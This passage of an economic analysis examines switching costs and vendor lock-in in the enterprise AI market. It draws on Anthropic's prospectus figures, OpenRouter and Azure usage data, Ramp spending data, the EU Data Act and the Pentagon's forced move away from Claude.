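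In Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?*, the advantage lasts only if customer data adds a lot of value, keeps that value, has few substitutes and leads to improvements that rivals cannot easily copy. AI models meet these conditions only in part:

- **Value.** A new model can already answer most customer questions before it has learned anything about the company. What it learns from use matters most in rare cases, such as an unusual kind of refund fraud.
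- **Diminishing returns.** An agent may pick up most of a company's rules in its first few thousand conversations, which a rival's agent could do as well.
- **Durability.** Facts about the company stay useful, but a record of the mistakes one model tends to make loses its value when the next model makes different ones.
- **Substitutes and copying.** Vendors can pay experts to write examples. They can also study a rival's product and imitate the features they see.

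According to Hagiu and Wright, a company with less data can also win if it learns faster, because each new customer is worth more to it and it can afford to charge less.

The main AI vendors' standard business terms bar them from training their models on a customer's data unless the customer agrees, which prevents most across-user learning from business use. Vendors can still learn from consumers, from businesses that opt in and from their own staff. That may make their models better, but it gives a particular business no reason to stay once a rival's model is as good. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright consider data network effects usually weaker than standard network effects and less likely to cause lock-in, even without such a ban.

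Within-user learning is a more serious tie, since the terms do not stop an agent from keeping notes for the company it works for. Suppose that after a year of corrections the customer-service agent resolves 80% of conversations, while a new one without the notes starts at 74% and takes three months to catch up at a steady rate. The new agent would pass about 18,000 extra conversations to people in that time, which would cost $90,000. The move would then cost $230,000 instead of $140,000 and take 19 months to pay for itself.

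Whether the company has to pay that $90,000 depends on who holds the notes. *ExpHarness* (2026) stored an agent's experience outside the model and then replaced the model. The new model could use the stored experience, but it did not do quite as well as one that had gathered its own.

### Who should own the harness?

Several writers expect vendors to create lasting ties in the software around the model. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) draws a comparison with Oracle's databases. SQL, the standard query language, worked on any database, but companies wrote decades of business rules in Oracle's own language, PL/SQL, and had to rewrite them if they left. Messer co-founded an AI company that the article praises, so it is partly a sales pitch, but the comparison is a good one. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers, with the vendor's memory and permission system,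 could accumulate rules similarly. Each rule would take an afternoon to add, like the applications that companies connect to Active Directory.

Exporting its data may not be enough to free a company from an AI vendor. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) describes a hypothetical policy team that loses its vendor. The team still has every finished document but can no longer tell which sources supported a claim or which of its corrections had become rules. In the same example, a team of programmers in the same office loses almost nothing because its history is in its own code repository.

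The opposing view is that companies can keep these layers and rent only the model. Neely (2026), in *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work*, reports a version of this from the investor Matt Turck. Each time an agent completes a task, it leaves a record of what it tried, which tools it used and where it failed. Most companies throw these records away, but Turck thinks they should use them to train smaller open-weight models for their routine work and rent frontier models for the rest. Neely admits that this takes people with rare skills, most of whom work at a handful of AI companies.

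Owning the harness is more practical than training a model. Li and colleagues compared Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models, with independent ones. In four of six comparisons, an independent harness scored higher than the vendor's with the same model. Codex was never the best choice for GPT. But in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92% of tasks in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored about 78% to 79% in every harness. Vendors can train their models to work with their own harnesses. If those harnesses come to perform much better with the vendors' models than Li and colleagues found, a company that insists on an independent one will get lower-quality work.

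Letting the vendor run everything is also risky. OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations and files on OpenAI's servers and ran some of the agent's tools there. OpenAI shut it down in August 2026 after a year's notice, and customers had to rewrite their programs even if they stayed with OpenAI. A company that kept its agent's memory in its own database would have avoided part of that work. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that developers describe every harness by the same eight components, which would make such moves easier to plan.

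The argument that companies can own these layers is convincing for a large company with its own programmers, but it is less clear how many will do so. Putting a model's name in a settings file takes minutes, yet almost none of the projects in Kim's sample had done it. Many of those were probably small or hobby projects, but a busy IT department may behave similarly when the vendor's own memory and permission tools are already there and work well. Companies that want independence from the AI vendor also need somewhere else to keep their agents' accounts, permissions and logs. For many, the obvious place is Entra ID, which would let them change models but make them a little more dependent on Microsoft.

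## How AI vendors sell to companies: usage fees, commitments and cloud marketplaces

A company that could rebuild its customer-service agent on a rival's model in 1,400 hours must also end its contract with the old vendor. This is often easy because many companies pay AI vendors only for what they use and make few other commitments.

### Seats and usage fees

Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 seats under a one-year contract. After three months, it moves 40% of the work to a rival's product. It still owes the full $360,000 for the year, plus whatever the rival charges. If it had instead been spending $30,000 a month on usage fees, moving the work would save it $108,000 over the remaining nine months, which it could put toward the rival's charges.

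Usage fees also let spending rise without a new purchase. An agent may call a model many times to finish one task, so a customer's bill can grow even when its number of users does not, as Sacra's *Anthropic* explains. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost.

Many contracts combine the two methods. Anthropic's self-service plan for enterprises starts at $20 per seat per month, billed annually, and charges for usage at API rates. If 1,000 employees each use $60 of tokens a month, the company pays $240,000 a year for seats and $720,000 for usage. Halving its usage would cut the bill by 37.5%.

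### Anthropic's customers and its suppliers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, provides the most detailed evidence of how firmly such contracts bind customers. Of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year, about $13.1 billion, or 80%, came from businesses paying usage fees, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Much of the revenue came under contracts that let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

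At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in "remaining performance obligations". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) defines these as deferred revenue (payments for services Anthropic has yet to deliver) plus amounts still to come under non-cancellable contracts. Revenue beyond that depends on customers continuing to choose Claude. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

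Anthropic has made much firmer promises to its own suppliers. These are the figures after it amended the prospectus on 2 November, as reported by Sacra and by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Contracted future revenue, 30 September | $13.8 billion |
| Spending commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |
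| Spending commitments due before 2031 | $447.5 billion |
| All spending commitments, running to 2045 | $895.4 billion |

Nearly all of the commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and they total about 65 times the contracted revenue. The payments stretch over almost two decades, so that ratio exaggerates the immediate danger. Still, at the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its revenue was still growing quickly.

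*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. But according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

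#### What 900% retention means

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this figure by dividing what a group of customers spends now by what the same group spent a year ago. It is a poor measure of how many customers stayed. If 100 customers each spent $1,000 a year ago, and 20 have since left while the other 80 now spend $11,250 each, net revenue retention is still 900%.

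The figure shows that existing customers greatly increased their spending, which they are unlikely to have done if they were unhappy with Claude. It cannot show whether they would stay if a rival offered something better. It also excludes their spending with other vendors, so a customer could have increased its spending ninefold at Anthropic and twentyfold at OpenAI.

#### A few very large customers

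Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, accounting for 74% of its revenue. About 250 spent more than $10 million. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, but the top five still provided about 25%, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If one of them moved half its work elsewhere, Anthropic could lose more than $800 million in revenue over nine months.

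Most other customers have less reason to shop around. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of the companies' total expenses in the third quarter. Saving 30% on such a small share of expenses may not be worth a manager's time, particularly if switching requires months of testing. Companies will have more reason to shop around if AI becomes one of their main costs.

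### Why vendors want minimum commitments

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so it spent about $58 on these for every $100 of revenue. If customers cut their spending by 20% and these costs stayed the same, the remaining $42 would fall to $22.

Anthropic could have reduced its computing bill, because about $5 billion of it came from short-term commitments. These cost much more than multi-year ones and were a main reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity, which should improve its margins but will also leave it more exposed if customers go elsewhere.

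It has therefore been trying to sign business customers to non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum commitment, in exchange for a discount on tokens. Suppose a company's yearly usage costs $1.25 million at list prices. Its vendor offers a 20% discount if the company commits to spending $1 million a year for three years, while a rival charges 30% less than the list price:

| Yearly cost | No commitment | $1 million commitment |
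|---|---|---|
| Keep all the work with the vendor | $1,250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Move 40% to the rival | $1,100,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Move everything to the rival | $875,000 | $1,875,000 |

A commitment removes the saving a company would otherwise get from moving some or all of its work to another vendor, because the company pays both vendors for whatever it moves. Similarly, a PC maker under Microsoft's per-processor licence paid for both operating systems when it installed a rival's.

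But the commitment covers only the first $1 million. If the company's usage doubles, it can send the additional work to the rival for $875,000 instead of paying its vendor $1 million. A fixed minimum therefore becomes less effective as a customer grows, at least until the vendor negotiates a larger one.

Signing for three years is also a bet on prices. If prices stay the same, the company pays $3 million instead of $3.75 million. If they fall by half in each of the next two years, the same usage would cost about $2.2 million without a commitment. The committed dollars would buy more tokens after a price cut, but that helps only if the company needs them.

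Some buyers are wary of long commitments. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space." Forrester likewise advises Anthropic's customers to resist long-term contracts.

So far, customers' commitments to Anthropic have not kept up with its growth. Contracted future revenue rose by 28% between June and September, while quarterly revenue rose by 47%. As a result, the contracted amount fell from 2.8 months of revenue to 2.4, based on each quarter's sales. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts together reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Anthropic did not separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much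 revenue it gave up to keep customers.

### Buying a model through a cloud provider

Large companies often promise Amazon, Microsoft or Google a minimum amount of spending on cloud services, and they can usually count AI models bought through that provider towards the total. Suppose a company has promised Amazon $10 million this year and expects to use only $9 million. If it buys $1 million of Claude directly from Anthropic, it still owes Amazon the full $10 million and spends $11 million in all. If it buys Claude through Amazon, it spends $10 million. The company may also not need to approve a new supplier, because the purchase falls under its existing contract with Amazon.

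Cloud marketplaces have become one of Anthropic's main sales channels. They accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Reuters calculated from a draft prospectus that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

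Cloud providers also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were handling 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might influence how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. The providers also sell competing models, and they profit both from selling Claude and from renting Anthropic the computers that run it.

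#### OpenAI leaves Microsoft's exclusive channel

For years Microsoft's Azure was the only large cloud that sold companies access to OpenAI's main models. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held exclusive rights in return. In October 2025 the two companies loosened the arrangement but kept OpenAI's API on Azure, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026. Under new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced that day, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, including Google. New products will still normally appear on Azure first. On 28 April, Amazon announced a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models.

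OpenAI gained access to companies whose spending commitments and security approvals were with Amazon or Google. Those companies now had less reason to move to Microsoft's Azure, though Microsoft kept a large stake in OpenAI and would benefit from OpenAI's sales on other clouds.

#### Does the cloud provider hold the customer?

A company that buys Claude through Bedrock can try an OpenAI model with the same contract, bill and sign-in system. This avoids the 200 hours of security and contract review for a new supplier in the customer-service example. The company still has to test its prompts and connectors, which takes most of the example's 1,400 hours, so staying with the same cloud provider removes only a small part of the work of changing models.

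The spending commitment is owed to the cloud provider, and Anthropic has no claim to it. If a company switches from Claude to GPT on Bedrock, its spending still counts towards its Amazon contract, and Amazon loses little. If the company leaves Amazon, it may have to pay Amazon the unspent part of its commitment, even if it continues to use Claude elsewhere.

The models are a weak reason to stay with a particular cloud, however, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude. A company's databases and other programs on Amazon are more likely to keep it there. This could change as companies give agents more work. Keeping an agent's memory and permissions in Amazon's agent service makes it harder to leave Amazon, while keeping them in Claude Managed Agents makes it harder to leave Anthropic. Claude Managed Agents runs agents for customers and charges $0.08 per active hour on top of token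 fees. Vendors also deal directly with employees who use Claude Code or ChatGPT, whichever company sends the bill.

### Deployment engineers and consultancies

AI vendors also send their own engineers to connect models to a customer's systems, which the industry calls forward deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a separate company for this work, with more than $4 billion from investors. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy that would bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

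Anthropic relies heavily on outside firms. Sacra reports that Anthropic committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to training, technical support and joint marketing for these partners. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC uses it internally and in client projects. PwC says that in one of those projects, an insurance underwriting process that took ten weeks now takes ten days.

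These engineers and consultants can embed a model much faster than a customer's own staff. They write the connectors and decide where the agent stores its notes, and the customer may not understand every choice they make. Microsoft's consultants did something similar when they installed the G5 security tools at federal agencies.

The same engineers can also help a customer leave. Moving the customer-service agent to a rival would cost $140,000 in labour, and the rival would then collect $336,000 a year in model fees. The rival could pay for the move with about five months of those fees, not counting its own computing costs. A rival that expects the customer to stay for several years may consider this a good investment.

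A consultancy with thousands of people trained on Claude will find it easiest to recommend Claude again. But it can work with several vendors and earns fees from migrations, so it has less reason than Anthropic to make it hard for customers to leave. Head counts such as Deloitte's 470,000 show how many people can use Claude, which is weak evidence of how much they depend on it.

### One-dollar offers to the US government

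In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer within days and extended it to Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered its Grok models at $0.42 for 18 months. The General Services Administration arranged the deals.

Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts very low first prices when sellers expect to charge more later. For an agency with 10,000 employees, a later price of $20 per employee per month would bring in $2.4 million a year. If a vendor thought a free year would raise its chance of winning that contract by 10 percentage points, it could expect an extra $240,000 in the following year alone. The vendors may also have wanted political goodwill, or a government customer to mention to other buyers.

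Several AI vendors made these offers at about the same time, so an agency could try ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok side by side for less than $2. Microsoft's free G5 upgrade, by contrast, replaced security tools that agencies then stopped buying. An agency that has only given staff a chatbot can drop it more easily than an agency that has removed its old security software can drop the G5.

Anthropic never reached an ordinary renewal because in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after a dispute over limits on military use. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from its purchasing programme, and Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. Trump gave the Defense Department six months to phase the products out, which suggests that replacing Claude there would take more than changing a line of code.

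OpenAI's first one-year offers began to expire in August 2026. There appear to be no public figures on how many agencies then moved to full-price contracts. So the evidence that near-free software leads to paid renewals still comes mainly from the G5.

### The EU Data Act

European customers have a legal right to switch. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers "data processing services", a category that includes rented servers and software delivered over the internet. It sets these limits:

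- A contract cannot require more than two months' notice before a switch begins.
- The provider must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. It can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- The customer must then have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.
- Until 12 January 2027 the provider can charge no more for switching than the switch costs it. After that date it cannot charge at all.

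The law does not count early termination penalties as switching charges. A customer with a three-year minimum commitment can give notice after one year but may therefore still owe compensation for the other two. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services and for smaller providers with older contracts.

The Act's definition of a data processing service does not mention AI. A hosted assistant or agent platform fits the definition fairly well, because customers rent shared computing resources on demand. A model API probably does too, although courts have not yet settled exactly which services are covered. A model that a company downloads and runs on its own computers would not fit the definition.

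Even where the Act applies, the provider must hand over only the data that customers put in or generated through use, and it can withhold material protected by its own intellectual property or trade secrets. The customer-service agent's conversation history should therefore be portable, and there is a good case that its notes on past corrections are too, but the fine-tuned copy of a closed model probably is not. The Act also does not require an AI vendor to make the notes work equally well with a rival's model, so the customer would still have to do the testing.

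## How often companies change AI models

Most companies have contracts that let them leave an AI vendor fairly easily, but few leave. They change models often, usually by moving to their vendor's next model or adding a second vendor.

### Turnover among the leading models

The most detailed records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one API and pay a single bill. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected its daily figures for 2025. They added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that show which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon.)

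In December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and in February none of them had come out yet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a leader early in the year, was hardly used there by December.

The leading vendor also changed, from among Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The market did not become more or less concentrated, because the leader, whichever company it was, usually had between 25% and 50% of the tokens.

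The market is more concentrated within single types of work. The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Translation came close to 8,000, about the same as a two-way split of 89% and 11%. Programming was between 3,000 and 5,000. The index hardly changed when Demirer and colleagues counted vendors instead of models, so when developers used several models for one type of work, the models often came from the same vendor.

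### A marketplace for people who like to switch

OpenRouter's usage data overstates how readily companies in general change models. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of recent use is for programming. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes these customers as wanting the option to switch, and predicts that large companies with tested integrations will move more slowly.

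This bias makes any loyalty on OpenRouter more interesting. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that developers took up new models within weeks, but that many kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet even when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to be better and cheaper. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, that developers may have trusted the brand, or that their coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last of these closely resembles a switching cost.

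In a similar example, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models kept about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, although open models were far cheaper. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, which seems wrong because changing models on OpenRouter takes so little work. The 80% share is better evidence that many developers preferred the closed models.

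OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z published a study of 100 trillion tokens in December 2025. About 40% of the users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro soon after release were still using that model five months later, a larger share than among people who started later. OpenRouter and a16z argue that the early users had a task no previous model could do well, and stayed with the first one that could. Some of the other 60% may have moved to a newer model from the same vendor, so the figure may understate loyalty to vendors.

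### Why using several models can mean loyalty to one

The Azure records are better evidence about established companies. The share of Azure's AI customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But in June 2025 most of the customers using several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one, though a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second.

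Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these companies were experimenting. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent runs all 200,000 monthly conversations on one model and tries its 200 prompts on three others. It appears in the records as a user of four models, but three of the vendors earn almost nothing from it. A company that had divided its work might use one model for conversations and another for programming, and each would have a large share of the tokens.

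Tokens are an imperfect measure of this because prices differ so much between models. If a company sends 950 million tokens a month to a model that costs $0.20 per million and 50 million to one that costs $4 per million, the first model accounts for 95% of the tokens but only $190 of the $390 bill. Some companies that appear to be experimenting may be sensibly dividing their work between a cheap model and an expensive one.

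A bigger problem is that the 50% figure is a poor guide to how many companies used more than one vendor, because it counts models regardless of who made them. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time. A company that used GPT-4o for hard questions and a smaller OpenAI model for easy ones counted as multi-homing, and so did one that upgraded mid-month. But a company that bought GPT from Azure and Claude from Amazon could appear to use only one model.

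Fradkin's evidence on multi-homing has a different limitation, which is that it covers apps rather than individual users. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, each sent a lot of work to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models. But thousands of programmers use these apps, and most may each stick to one favourite model.

### Upgrades and departures

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as fast as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Much the same happened when Claude 4 Sonnet came out, although many developers kept using 3.7. On Azure, the share of companies using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o came out.

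These customers had to do some testing, but less than if they had changed vendors (870 hours rather than 1,400 in the customer-service example), and their vendor kept the revenue. Customers can therefore change models often while rarely changing vendors.

A vendor's market share can fall sharply without customers leaving. Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share of usage on OpenRouter within a week, partly because xAI had arranged for some coding apps to offer it free, while use of the other leading models continued on its previous trend. If Anthropic handles 40 billion of a marketplace's 100 billion daily tokens and a free model adds 60 billion more, Anthropic's share drops from 40% to 25% even if it keeps all its customers.

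*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11% of enterprise teams had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. The figures match those in a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. Similarly, only about 8% of the public code projects that Kim studied changed vendor when their model was retired.

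The same paper reports that OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Shares can shift this much even if few customers leave, because the market was growing so quickly. If total spending tripled from $100 million to $300 million, a vendor whose share fell from 50% to 27% would still increase its sales from $50 million to $81 million. Newer vendors can win much of the new spending while existing customers stay with their current vendor, as in the "fat cat" model of a large incumbent. This is still a problem for OpenAI, because a vendor that keeps its customers but misses their new projects will soon be a small part of their budgets.

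Some companies switch vendors completely. Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A startup like this has an unusually strong reason to look for a cheaper model, because the model is one of its main costs.

### What large companies report

In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a survey of executives at 100 large companies, some 81% of which used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. They work for a16z, which invests in OpenAI, as they disclose.

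That count includes models that a company was only testing. 63% of the companies used Anthropic's models, but only 44% used them in production. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and accounted for about 56% of the companies' spending on models. As on Azure, many companies seem to have used several models but spent most of their money on one vendor's.

The survey also found that 65% preferred to buy from their existing software suppliers when they could, because they trusted them, already had the integrations and could avoid a new purchasing process. The most important of these suppliers is Microsoft, with its Copilot assistant. This preference makes it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to sell their own applications, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing customers are loyal to them.

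Wang and colleagues write that switching costs are rising, which favours vendors that won customers early. They point out that many companies still use OpenAI's older models because these "work well enough". While 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 had been out for less than two months, and a customer who is content with an old model may have no reason to change it. Switching costs may well be rising as companies build more agents, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for them. They also warn that they did not choose the companies at random and that the sample may include too many enthusiasts.

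### Most of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also pay Anthropic

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its American business customers pay each AI vendor. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. The January 2026 figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the April figures from its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and the October figures, the latest available, from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

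| Share of businesses, 2026 | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Pay OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Pay for any AI | 46.8% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| **Pay both, at least** | **8.6%** | **16.1%** | **28.6%** |

Ramp's posts do not include the last row, but it follows from the others. In October the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI at all, at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers and 64% of Anthropic's. (Both vendors' figures jumped soon after April, possibly because Ramp changed its method, so the trend is less certain than the October overlap.)

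So as Anthropic grew, companies added it alongside their existing AI vendors much more often than they replaced those vendors. The clearest sign of replacement is in April, when Anthropic gained 3.8 percentage points and OpenAI lost 2.9, while the share of businesses paying for any AI barely moved. Some companies evidently dropped OpenAI that month. By August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) was reporting a recovery.

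New vendors can still win business customers. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%.

Customer counts are a poor guide to spending, however. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. These are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. The median business spends only $16.32 per employee per month on AI, so for many companies adding a second vendor may mean buying a few extra subscriptions. Ramp's data probably also omit many purchases of Claude through Amazon or Google, because companies pay for those as part of their cloud bills.

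### The Pentagon removes Claude

Companies that choose to change vendor are probably the ones that find it easiest, so their experience may understate how hard switching is for everyone else. A forced switch avoids this problem. The US Defense Department, for example, had to stop using Claude after its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, whatever its staff thought of the price or the alternatives.

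The six-month phase-out also applied to the department's contractors, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks. It was also part of Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets.

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that the technical swap would take minutes but retraining staff would take much longer. People who spoke to Defense One (2026) in February thought replacing Claude's capability could take a year or more. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could alone take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's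 AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a republished BBC report.

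Some of that time reflects reluctance to switch. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly because the government and Anthropic might settle, and some Pentagon staff delayed because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. An appeals court ruling on 25 September made a quick return to Claude less likely (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

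#### What the military lost

Reuters gave the best account of the losses in a March report published by Air Force Times (2026). Staff went back to Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. Programmers lost Claude Code, and other staff faced losing the agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and one source expected that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Nobody appears to have published the total cost.

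By the autumn, the people in charge described the change as painless. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reason to say so, since Michael was defending his department's policy and Palantir holds Maven contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion. But seven months is also long enough for rivals' models to improve, so the frustration in March and the satisfaction in September could both be genuine.

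One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the military's own AI platform, which did not allow API access or let staff build agents. Replacing Claude with another model did not cause those limits.

Most companies should be able to switch faster than the Pentagon did because they do not have to certify software for classified networks, but they also have less power over their suppliers. Maven was probably one of the hardest systems to convert, but Palantir finished it months before the rest of the department, apparently because it had a billion dollars at stake.

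Munich took about a decade to replace Windows and Office, and Schleswig-Holstein is still replacing them. By that standard, the Pentagon was barely locked in to Claude. But Anthropic announced its $200 million defence contract only in July 2025, so Claude had less than a year to become embedded under it, and the same order might be much harder to carry out in 2030.

### Nineteen days without Fable

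On 12 June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He cited concerns about the models' cybersecurity capabilities. Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* explains that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen users in real time.

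When a US export order shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, sessions in progress ended in errors and new requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so they kept their contracts, connectors and permissions, but their prompts were suddenly running on a less capable model that they may not have tested. ITECS's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide by 1 July and Mythos for approved American organisations.

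There appear to be no public figures on how many customers moved to another vendor as a result. Any departures were small compared with Anthropic's growth in the following quarter. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because Fable was back after 19 days, which is too short a time for most companies to test and launch a rival's model.

The interruption did give companies a reason to prepare a second vendor's model in advance. If the customer-service agent resolved 80% of its 200,000 monthly conversations and lost access to all of its vendor's models for 19 days, people would have to handle about 100,000 extra conversations, which would cost roughly $500,000. Preparing a rival's model would cost about $140,000, and the company would have to repeat much of that work as both vendors retired old models. If it had to spend the full $140,000 every year, it would save money only if such an interruption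 happened at least once every three or four years.

A cheaper precaution is to prepare the rival's model for only the most important tasks and send it a few percent of the traffic to check that it still works. In usage records like Azure's, a company that does this looks just like one that is experimenting.

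## Copilot: selling AI through software that companies already own

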